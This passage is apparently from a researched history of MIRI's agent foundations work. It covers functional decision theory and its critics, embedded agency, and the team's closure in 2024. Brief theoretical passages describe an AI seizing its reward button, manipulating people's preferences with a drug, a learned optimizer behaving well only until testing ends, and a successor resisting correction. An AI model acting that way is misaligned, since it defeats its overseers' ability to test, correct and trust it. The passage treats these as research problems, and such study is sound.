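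In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent serves as the copy. The FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so it takes one. But the presence of termites does not depend on anyone's decision procedure, so the FDT agent refuses to pay the blackmailer, as a CDT agent would. It therefore does well in both cases, while CDT and EDT agents each do badly in one.

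Yudkowsky and Soares adapted a method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as arrows between variables in a graph. His operator "do" sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. Let V be the value of the outcome, x the agent's observations, P its beliefs and G the graph. The theories then differ only in the quantity that the chosen action a should maximize, where E stands for the expected value:

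- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on a mathematical fact, the output of the FDT procedure on its inputs. The graph has to show what else depends on that fact.

### The missing account of "what if"

A deterministic procedure gives its output as a matter of logic, so asking what would happen if it gave a different one means supposing something mathematically false, such as that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Philosophers call such a question a counterpossible, and MIRI's researchers usually spoke of logical counterfactuals. Pearl had shown how to infer the arrows in a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody had a comparable method for arrows that start from mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares called this "perhaps the largest open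 problem" for FDT. They assumed that the agent has the right graph, and they drew the graph themselves in all their worked examples.

They considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false. But these mathematicians usually don't know yet whether the conjecture is false. Reasoning this way is harder for an agent that can work out its own choice, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

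An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its small world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof. But let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

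1. Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's theory can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical mistake, but P is true only because the agent acts on it. Thinking longer doesn't help. An agent that searches for shorter proofs first gets the $10 in this simple world, but if the world's code is harder to analyse, the shortest proof is again misleading.

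A little uncertainty about its own actions doesn't always solve the problem for an agent, although people often suggest it would, since a real agent can never be sure what its hardware will do. Yudkowsky and Soares described an EDT agent that chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent believes that it nearly always takes the $1, it expects that taking the $100 would mean a cosmic ray had hit it, and that it would lose $900 overall. So it takes the $1, and its belief stays accurate.

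Another suggestion is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant objected that an action can have different results as a rare experiment than as a policy. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but will not hire an agent that steals as a policy. An agent that learns from its random thefts will therefore conclude that stealing is profitable.

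Humans easily take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant did not expect advanced AI systems to get such a simple choice wrong. They used the example to show that nobody had managed to write down what a sensible decision-maker does here.

### Objections from philosophers

FDT won few supporters among academic decision theorists. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) he explained why it was rejected. He had recommended another round of major revisions, but the paper had already been through one, and the editors turned it down. He thought the paper made a significant point, but unclearly, and overlooked close predecessors such as Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory.

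Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong. Suppose somebody can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never face such a threat again. An FDT agent refuses to pay because blackmailers tend not to threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz called this insane, since it is too late to avoid the threat.

A commenter replied that if the blackmailer predicts well, FDT agents will rarely receive threats and so will do better overall. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he preferred a different test, which was whether a theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. He admitted he could not prove this test was the right one. He also gave a case where he saw no advantage for FDT even on average. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the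 same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so as an FDT agent he has the child and is miserable.

Schwarz advised engineers to keep CDT and change the agent's preferences. A CDT agent that cares about its copy will cooperate with it in the prisoner's dilemma, and a vengeful one will refuse blackmail. Either agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought such situations practically never arise.

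In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill made the same point with a more extreme case. An agent faces two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note explaining this. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect anyone later. An FDT agent takes the left box. MacAskill argued that an agent that knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

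In reply, Demski defended taking the left box by considering the odds before the prediction was made. An agent with a policy of taking the left box loses nothing except in one case in a trillion trillion, while an agent with a policy of taking the right box always loses $100. By that measure, the left box is better unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. He compared the objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepts a bet at overwhelmingly good odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter pointed out that this defence has a gap if the predictor worked by running a simulation that also saw a bomb, because the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation. A selfish agent would take the right box, because its choice matters to it only if it is the real one. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole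 histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

The other objections concern what FDT recommends. Schwarz pointed out that in mathematics anything follows from a false supposition. If FDT agents take one box, then supposing that FDT outputs two boxes implies both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. MacAskill questioned whether there is any fact about which procedure a physical object runs. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run the same procedure if and only if the sign means the opposite in that country. He also noted that a predictor might rely only on a statistic, such as a tendency of Scots to take one box. Such a predictor wouldn't run anything like the agent's procedure, so FDT seems to favour taking both boxes, although the case for taking one looks much the same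 as when the predictor does run that procedure.

Demski was willing to accept taking both boxes in some cases of the last kind. He agreed that the problem of logical counterfactuals would look damning if another theory could avoid it, but he thought none could. Physics is mathematical, so a CDT agent that imagines a different act also has to imagine a mathematical falsehood, and an EDT agent has to deal with being able to prove what it will do.

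The argument over the blackmail and bomb cases is a stalemate, since each side measures success in a way that favors its own theory. The objection about logical counterfactuals is more damaging because it doesn't rely on anyone's intuitions. FDT gives no answer unless someone has already worked out what depends on the agent's decision procedure.

MIRI had a reason to persist that matters less to most philosophers. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would, given the chance, rewrite itself to stop using CDT in those encounters. CDT therefore does not tile, and what the agent's developers established about it might not hold after the rewrite. MacAskill proposed applying CDT to dispositions as well as acts, so that defecting can be the right act even when it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. This explains why a CDT agent would want to change, but it doesn't describe an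 agent that wouldn't want to.

One defence of FDT, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), did pass peer review and appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*. It gives new counterexamples to CDT and EDT and presents FDT as a theory that handles both sets. Its argument also relies on subjunctive dependence. The two sides have not moved much closer since, and a July 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, describes the debate as at an impasse.

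### Agents smaller than their world

In late 2018 Demski and Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, presented decision theory as one of four parts of a larger problem they called embedded agency. Their illustrated series of posts, which they later turned into a paper, contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game from outside it. He can hold the whole game in his head and affects it only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material and can alter herself.

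Demski and Garrabrant argued that existing theories describe Alexei. Their main example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain an agent like it. Demski and Garrabrant made this criticism informally. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) worked to state such failures exactly and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI.

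Besides the problem of logical counterfactuals, Demski and Garrabrant described a difficulty with UDT. A UDT agent has to choose its policy before it learns anything, when it is least able to choose well. With two actions and ten possible observations, an agent that waits for its observation has two options to compare, but one that plans ahead has 1,024 policies. A UDT agent also has to foresee every situation, and a small agent in a large world will meet some that it never thought of.

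The second part, embedded world-models, is about how an agent can represent a world larger than itself. A standard Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Many of the guarantees for such learners assume that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true, but that hypothesis would be too large for Emmy to store. Without it, the learner is still guaranteed to predict almost as well as the best hypothesis it has, but its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may be wrong about what causes what.

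The world may also react to the model. Demski and Garrabrant imagined someone mapping an unfinished road while the builders look at each map and build the road differently to make the map wrong. MIRI had a partial solution, reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed in 2015. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device, and they answer at random when a definite answer would be contradictory. Agents that use them can reason about each other without paradox, but this requires unlimited computing power.

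Robust delegation is the problem of handing a goal to something more capable than oneself. It includes the question of trust studied in Vingean reflection, and also the difficulty that the agent handing over the goal usually cannot state it exactly. By Goodhart's law, a measure that correlates with what people want tends to stop doing so once somebody optimizes it. For instance, height correlates with skill at basketball, but a team picked for height alone will disappoint. A measure can also fail because it doesn't cause the thing it correlates with, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain.

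Taylor had proposed a partial remedy called quantilization. Suppose there is a trusted range of actions on which the measure overestimates the true value by at most c on average. If an agent picks at random from the top fraction f of that range, the measure will overestimate the value of its choice by at most c/f on average. If c is 0.1 points and f is 1%, the bound is 10 points. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions the measure gets wrong. But somebody still has to supply the trusted range and c, and a smaller f improves apparent performance but increases risk. The agent also has no particular reason to build successors that follow the same rule.

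Letting the agent learn the goal creates other problems. An agent that maximizes a reward signal has a reason to seize the button that produces the signal. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that instead judges expected outcomes by its current estimate of what people value. This agent gains nothing from seizing the button, but if it aims to satisfy human preferences, it might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

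Subsystem alignment, a topic added since the 2014 agenda, concerns conflict inside an agent. A developer who can't write a program to solve a problem may search through a huge number of candidates for one that works, as machine learning does. The program this search finds may be an optimizer with its own goal, which Demski and Garrabrant called a mesa-optimizer. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things. A mesa-optimizer that understands its situation might behave well only until testing ends.

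They used a simple case to argue that testing cannot rule this out. Suppose the developer needs a program that prints only 1s, and can't read the code. Some programs will print 1s for a long time and then a 0. The longest such delay grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so no feasible test is long enough to give certainty, even for fairly short programs. This is a worst case, and developers can partly inspect what they have trained. Still, of the four parts, this one is the closest to modern machine learning. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, developed it at length in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

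Demski and Garrabrant argued that researchers are using the wrong basic concepts of agency, and that developers would be in a bad position if they had to build powerful systems with those concepts. They were careful not to claim that each puzzle matches a way real systems will fail, and they compared the work to science pursued out of curiosity rather than to engineering. Their argument is more modest than a list of expected failures, but it is harder to test, because good or bad behaviour in a real system is weak evidence about whether the concepts are wrong.

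### Questions open in 2021

Demski and Garrabrant named ten major open problems. All ten were still open at the end of 2021, although Garrabrant had by then published finite factored sets, a new mathematical approach to time and causation.

1. Logical counterfactuals: what would follow if a program gave an output that it provably does not give?
2. Copies and predictors: how much does an agent's choice determine about something that resembles it or predicts it only roughly?
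3. Logical updatelessness: how can an agent commit to the best policy before it has worked out the mathematics on which that policy depends?
4. Logical uncertainty: what are good beliefs about mathematics after a limited amount of computation, given that the guarantees of logical induction hold only in the limit?
5. Multi-level models: how should an agent combine descriptions of the same world at different levels, such as tables and atoms, when they don't quite agree?
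6. Ontological crises: what should an agent do when its goal refers to something that turns out not to exist in its better model of the world?
7. Vingean reflection: when can an agent that maximizes expected utility trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict?
8. Value learning: how can a system learn the goals of people who are inconsistent and easy to manipulate, without manipulating them?
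9. Corrigibility: how can an agent get a more capable successor to accept correction when the successor's own goal gives it a reason to resist?
10. Subsystem alignment: how can a system search for solutions without producing optimizers that work against it?

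## 2017 to June 2024: how MIRI lost confidence and closed the team

In December 2020, MIRI scaled back an engineering-heavy programme it had begun in 2017, and Soares said the programme had "largely failed". The Agent Foundations team continued its own theoretical work until June 2024, when MIRI closed the team because its leaders no longer expected such work to produce results in time. People often confuse the two events and mistake Soares's words for a judgment of agent foundations.

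### A new programme beside the old one

In 2017 MIRI's senior staff raised their estimate of the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive soon. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cites the money and talent entering the field, and AlphaGo, a program that went within a few months from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best, without any large conceptual advance. MIRI's researchers disagreed about the date, and on average they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035. But a shorter time until AGI would change which lines of research could pay off before it arrived.

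MIRI also scored its recent progress in each area of its agenda from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and Soares, then its executive director, forecast the scores for 2017.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and how an agent learns about a world it is part of | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance, which includes corrigibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
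| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Soares based his forecasts partly on how many hours MIRI would put into each area, so the low figures for 2017 to some extent reflect a decision to work on other things. MIRI also scored its own work, and its forecasts had been wrong before, as when it expected a 1 for Vingean reflection in 2016 and gave itself a 4. Still, MIRI's best scores were in a very mathematical area, and its worst were in the two areas that bear most directly on whether a powerful system would do what people want.

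The new programme grew out of ideas that Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had developed. It was separate from MIRI's 2016 programme on learning systems. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described three themes:

- A new basis for optimization that people could understand and align from the start. It would be an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network through many small adjustments, each meant to reduce its errors.
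- Parts of thinking that people could inspect directly, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI.
- Experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into software.

The staff built software to test their intuitions and wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up this work, whereas MIRI had only known how to speed up its earlier research with an unusual kind of mathematician. So MIRI sought engineers, and its *2018 in Review* (2019) lists Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, among the new recruits.

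Soares saw both programmes as attempts at what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. In his example, a child who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 is 0. Mathematicians such as Georg Cantor worked out better concepts, which students can now learn. Soares thought that words like "optimization" and "aiming" still needed to be clarified in the same way. He added that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

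In a December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) explained how such research might matter by working backwards from a good future. MIRI thought somebody would have to end the period in which any AI project could cause a catastrophe, most likely by using an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed for that job. Its developers would need a large enough lead over their competitors to spend time on safety, and they would have to understand what every part of the system was doing. MIRI expected that most designs could not be understood this well without years of delay. It wanted leading developers to choose designs that could, and hoped its research would help them.

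This was a lot to ask of AI companies. Soares was not trying to beat machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. A company would have had to adopt a safer method that might well be slower and more expensive, while its competitors kept scaling up machine learning, which already worked.

### Private by default

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. The policy covered agent foundations along with MIRI's other research, though MIRI still published some agent foundations work. Demski and Garrabrant's posts on embedded agency came out around the same time.

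One of Soares's reasons was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. This controls errors but does not speed up computing, and Soares thought MIRI should publish its insights as widely as possible if they were like that. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would have.

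He acknowledged that this risk matters less if AGI is near, because new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. He reported that researchers shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would get out. He did not think outsiders were missing much, because he considered MIRI's work at the time to be, at best, like the hundreds of pages of notes Michael Faraday wrote on electromagnetism. Most scientists, he argued, could safely wait until James Clerk Maxwell turned those notes into a few equations.

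Soares also listed the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers, get feedback from outside and raise money. It would help other researchers less and face the expense and awkwardness of keeping secrets. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about helping others less. He expected the other drawbacks to take full effect but still predicted a significant net gain in speed.

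Demski, who worked under the policy for more than five years, came to a different view. After he left in 2024, he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and his impression was that this slows it down significantly. He felt somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. MIRI's idea had always been that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but he was never clear about what. Neither he nor Soares measured the effect, but Demski's account is probably better evidence because he was describing what had happened, while Soares was making a forecast.

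The policy delayed some results. Soares mentioned in the 2018 announcement that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", since he was no longer spending much time writing papers.

### What "largely failed" referred to

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the 2017 programme but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later it announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the work back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares called the project largely a failure. It had been an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without going through gradient descent. He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope for it to keep it as their main work.

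Soares did not know whether the setback was due to MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Outsiders could do little to settle the question because MIRI had kept the technical details private. Soares was more certain that progress was too slow given how soon AGI might come. Some staff members left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme and others moved on to new experiments. Even after the setback, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the other alignment proposals they had seen.

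Agent foundations research had been running in parallel, and MIRI reported new results in the same update. MIRI considered two frameworks its most interesting public work of the year. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a physical situation, whereas in older models the boundary is given. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering, one of the difficulties Demski and Garrabrant had described for an agent smaller than its world. Demski also highlighted a revised argument that causal decision theory leads agents to accept bets that are sure to lose, calling it a "large-ish decision theory result".

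The failure of the 2017 programme is some evidence against agent foundations, because Soares had described the new work as continuous with the old and both depended on a small group clearing up basic concepts before AGI arrived. If relying on that was the mistake, agent foundations made it too. But the 2017 programme also tried to develop an alternative to gradient descent, a much more ambitious piece of engineering than anything in the 2014 agenda. If the programme failed for that reason, or because MIRI managed it badly, its failure is only weak evidence about the older research.

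### Support without much hope

For the next two years MIRI had no main research programme. In 2021 and 2022 it looked for better plans, talked with other people working on AI risk, wrote up its views and gave smaller-scale support to both research programmes (MIRI, 2024). The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

A member of MIRI's staff said in an online discussion during this period that the leaders had two standards for research. If an idea offered even a tiny amount of hope, they made sure it got funding, whether at MIRI or elsewhere. If it offered a significant amount of hope, they made it the focus of the whole organization, as they had done with the 2017 programme. No research they knew of met the higher standard. MIRI still funded Garrabrant, Demski and others because it thought alignment was so important, and existing ideas about it so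 poor, that their work was worth supporting. According to the staff member, the leaders accepted that MIRI's research had produced results but thought they were coming too slowly to prevent extinction.

So the team's position was already weak by 2022. MIRI's support for it depended on a low standard, which is easier to maintain when an organization has nothing better to focus on.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's leaders more than they had expected and made them more pessimistic about how much time was left. The public reaction to AI risk also surprised them, but made them more hopeful. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, and his article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI then joined hundreds of scientists and public figures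 in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Malo Bourgon, who took over from Soares as MIRI's chief executive that autumn, attended a forum in the US Senate, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doom was.

### The argument of January 2024

MIRI set out its new strategy in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The argument has four premises.

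1. AI systems smarter than humans may be only a few years away. MIRI had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median estimate for AGI was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.
2. If developers build such systems with anything like the present understanding of alignment, the result will very likely be human extinction.
3. Alignment research, including MIRI's own, is moving too slowly to change this in time.
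4. Governments may now be willing to stop or delay the technology.

MIRI concluded that it should work towards an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

The fourth premise was only that policy work, though very unlikely to succeed, was more likely to succeed than any other plan MIRI knew of. MIRI's evidence was mostly that influential people had started to pay attention, which falls far short of a treaty. But it argued that the groundwork might be useful later if a serious but survivable AI disaster changed people's minds.

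Readers of the update mostly challenged the third premise. One thought that researchers might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. This reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that others would fail. The history of physics shows that progress can come suddenly after a long period without any. Late-nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they believed light travelled, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and then Einstein published special relativity. But this example is drawn from fields that eventually succeeded, and we don't know how many equally confused fields never made progress.

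Another reader had been arguing with MIRI since 2011. The reader had once thought MIRI was overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and now thought it was probably overconfident about how hard alignment was. The reader estimated about a 50% chance that an alignment failure would destroy most of the future's value, which seemed to them more than enough to justify a pause.

MIRI used the third premise to support two conclusions that need different amounts of certainty. A substantial chance that alignment will fail is enough to justify a pause, but to justify giving up on a line of research, one needs to believe that it has almost no chance of helping, or that the money and effort would do much more good elsewhere. A member of MIRI's staff told readers that they were comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and that without it they would be much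 less keen on government intervention. The staff member added that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares.

The four premises did not require MIRI to close the Agent Foundations team, and in the same update MIRI promised to continue its alignment research and expand its research staff. But Soares and Yudkowsky went further in a footnote than the main text did. Both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, giving the team more time would not be enough.

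### A dissent in a footnote

Another footnote, headed "Lisa comments", contains an objection to the whole strategy, almost certainly by Lisa Thiergart. She is the only Lisa MIRI thanked in the first footnote, and MIRI introduced her in its newsletter as the manager of its research programme.

Thiergart agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but she thought its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for experimental work. She expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for major regulation within one to three years. She thought there was a lack of technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, that could convince government scientists and regulators. She also wanted MIRI to work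 on safety standards, including the open question of what regulators should measure.

Her dissent was only partly a defence of agent foundations. She suggested that MIRI use its experience in the field to develop theoretical frameworks that would support regulation. The team would have had to change its subject, since regulators have little immediate use for an account of logical counterfactuals. MIRI took up part of her proposal. Stewart reported that it was starting a team for technical research on AI governance, with Thiergart as one of the first two members.

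### The closure

On 29 May 2024 MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that stated its priorities more sharply than in January. It now put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. Its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide.

In its newsletter the following month, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and "sponsored" it within the institute. As AI advanced, they increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and called it a true attempt at one of humanity's most crucial challenges.

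This explanation is narrower than the one for ending the 2017 programme. Soares had said that the earlier project largely failed, but in 2024 MIRI did not say this about agent foundations or identify any result as mistaken. Both decisions were made partly because Soares and Yudkowsky thought the work was too slow for the time they believed was left.

MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team, either with a new focus or as an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. As fiscal sponsor, MIRI would have received donations for the team and handled its legal and financial administration, while the team ran its own research with money reserved for its use. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, which researches questions about the future of AI. The leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense", but MIRI did not explain why it rejected the other two options.

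A little over a month later, Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy and that he was out of a job. The process that led to the decision, and later his search for grants and work, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. MIRI therefore seems to have been reviewing the team's future for months before it announced the closure, quite possibly from soon after it had promised to continue its alignment research. Several people inside and outside MIRI told Demski to keep doing roughly what he had been doing, so at least some of his former colleagues still thought the work worthwhile.

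### What is a pause for?

One reader of the announcement was surprised that MIRI had rejected fiscal sponsorship. This reader argued that the benefit of pausing AI development is the extra time to solve problems, so if MIRI wanted a pause, it should also want somebody to be working on those problems. Another commenter similarly argued that a short delay achieves little if nobody does useful alignment research during it.

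A MIRI staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The staff member said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, but personally thought it was good that the research existed. Later in 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team described its remaining alignment research as "much less than before" (MIRI, 2024).

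The objection is a good one, and the reply does not fully meet it. MIRI's stated reason for closing the team was that theory would take too long, but a successful pause would allow more time. To use made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of a long pause, and that agent foundations has a 20% chance of solving something crucial with a pause and a 0.1% chance without one. The research then has about a 2.1% chance of succeeding overall, and 2 of those 2.1 percentage points come from the case with a pause. An organization working for a pause should therefore judge the research mainly by what it could achieve during one.

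Soares and Yudkowsky could have answered from their views on human enhancement. If the pause is meant to produce smarter people who will then solve alignment, today's theorists may not matter much. But the reader had anticipated this and suggested that one would want to hand those people as much earlier work as possible. MIRI could also have argued that theorists can wait until a pause is in place, and that its own staff should spend the meantime trying to get one. That is a reasonable argument about how to use MIRI's own money and attention, but a weaker reason to refuse fiscal sponsorship, which would have let other donors pay for the research, although MIRI would still have had some administrative work.

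### Theory for AI systems to work on

A supporter of the team drafted an open letter opposing the closure on different grounds. The supporter argued that there may be a period when AI systems can do a large share of alignment research but are not yet too dangerous to use. Researchers would then want well-developed theoretical questions to give these systems, and would have to prepare the questions beforehand.

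This is close to Soares and Fallenstein's view in 2014 that people have to understand a research task before they hand it to AI systems. On that view, rapid progress in AI makes the theory more urgent. It also changes what "too slow" means, because a small team would only have to formulate the questions well enough for AI systems to work on them, rather than answer them all itself.

The argument works only if there is such a period and people can check what the systems produce. Checking a proof is easier than checking that a definition of agency or trust is right, and much of agent foundations is a search for definitions. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that people at their present level of ability should attempt alignment at all, so they would presumably also doubt that such people could supervise an AI system doing it.

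### Whether the team needed MIRI

The supporter never published the letter. After talking to the team, the supporter decided that a separate institution would be healthier than an organization whose leaders had little hope for the team's work, because the researchers could raise their own money, control their own budget and set their own agendas. Another reader added that a split would free MIRI to be more controversial in its advocacy, and might help the researchers get money from funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

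These are good reasons for a separation, and the point about politics may be the best case against fiscal sponsorship by MIRI. A group sponsored by MIRI could have shared its reputation while MIRI campaigned to shut down frontier AI. But separation has these benefits only if the new institution exists. When MIRI announced the closure, the supporter was still helping the researchers look for a sponsor, and they had not agreed on a leadership structure or a common agenda.

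In late 2025 a MIRI employee still thought well of the team. A sceptical reader had asked which of MIRI's past projects were great successes, and the employee, giving a personal opinion, answered that the Agent Foundations team felt like "a slam dunk at the time". The employee wrote that it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. By contrast, the employee thought a research push in "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The description of that push fits the 2017 programme, though the dates don't quite match. MIRI was raising money at the time, so the employee was likely to be somewhat generous about its past. The employee was also judging the team by its influence on other people's thinking, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky had asked whether it would produce significant results before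 time ran out.

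## Mid-2024 to 2026: where the researchers and the money went

After MIRI closed its agent foundations team, the number of people working full-time in the field probably fell by between a third and a little over half. The estimate is rough because MIRI's announcement did not list the team's members, and the most useful count of AI safety staff leaves out most independent researchers. At least one former member of the team spent months looking for funding. MIRI did not run short of money, and it spent more in the year after the closure than in the year of the closure.

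### Who was on the team

MIRI's announcement of the team's departure named only Garrabrant, and a staff member acknowledged in late 2024 that the team page on the institute's website was out of date. Working out who else was on the team therefore means relying on hiring notices, grant records and what the researchers have written about themselves.

The record is clearest for Demski, who worked full-time on the team from 2017 to 2024. MIRI hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google, in March 2017 (MIRI, 2017), and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen joined that June, according to an old staff biography on MIRI's website. Herreshoff had co-written the 2013 paper on tiling, and Benson-Tilsen had worked on logical induction. But the 2017 hiring notice doesn't show who was still on the team in 2024.

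By spring 2026, MIRI's *Team* page listed 26 people, including Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein (a co-author of the 2014 agenda), both with the job title "Research". The list seems to have been current, since it left out a communications manager who had resigned only a few months earlier.

| Researcher | Earlier role at MIRI | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | The one member whom MIRI named when it announced the team's departure | Planned in 2024 to continue as an independent researcher; later position unclear |
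| Abram Demski | On the team from 2017 to 2024 | Independent researcher, with funding for 2025 and 2026 |
| Sam Eisenstat | Research fellow from 2017 | On MIRI's staff list, with a separate grant for his own research programme |
| Benya Fallenstein | Co-author of the 2014 agenda | On MIRI's staff list |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Researcher from 2017 | Not on the list; date of departure unclear |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Research fellow from 2017 | Not on the list; date of departure unclear |

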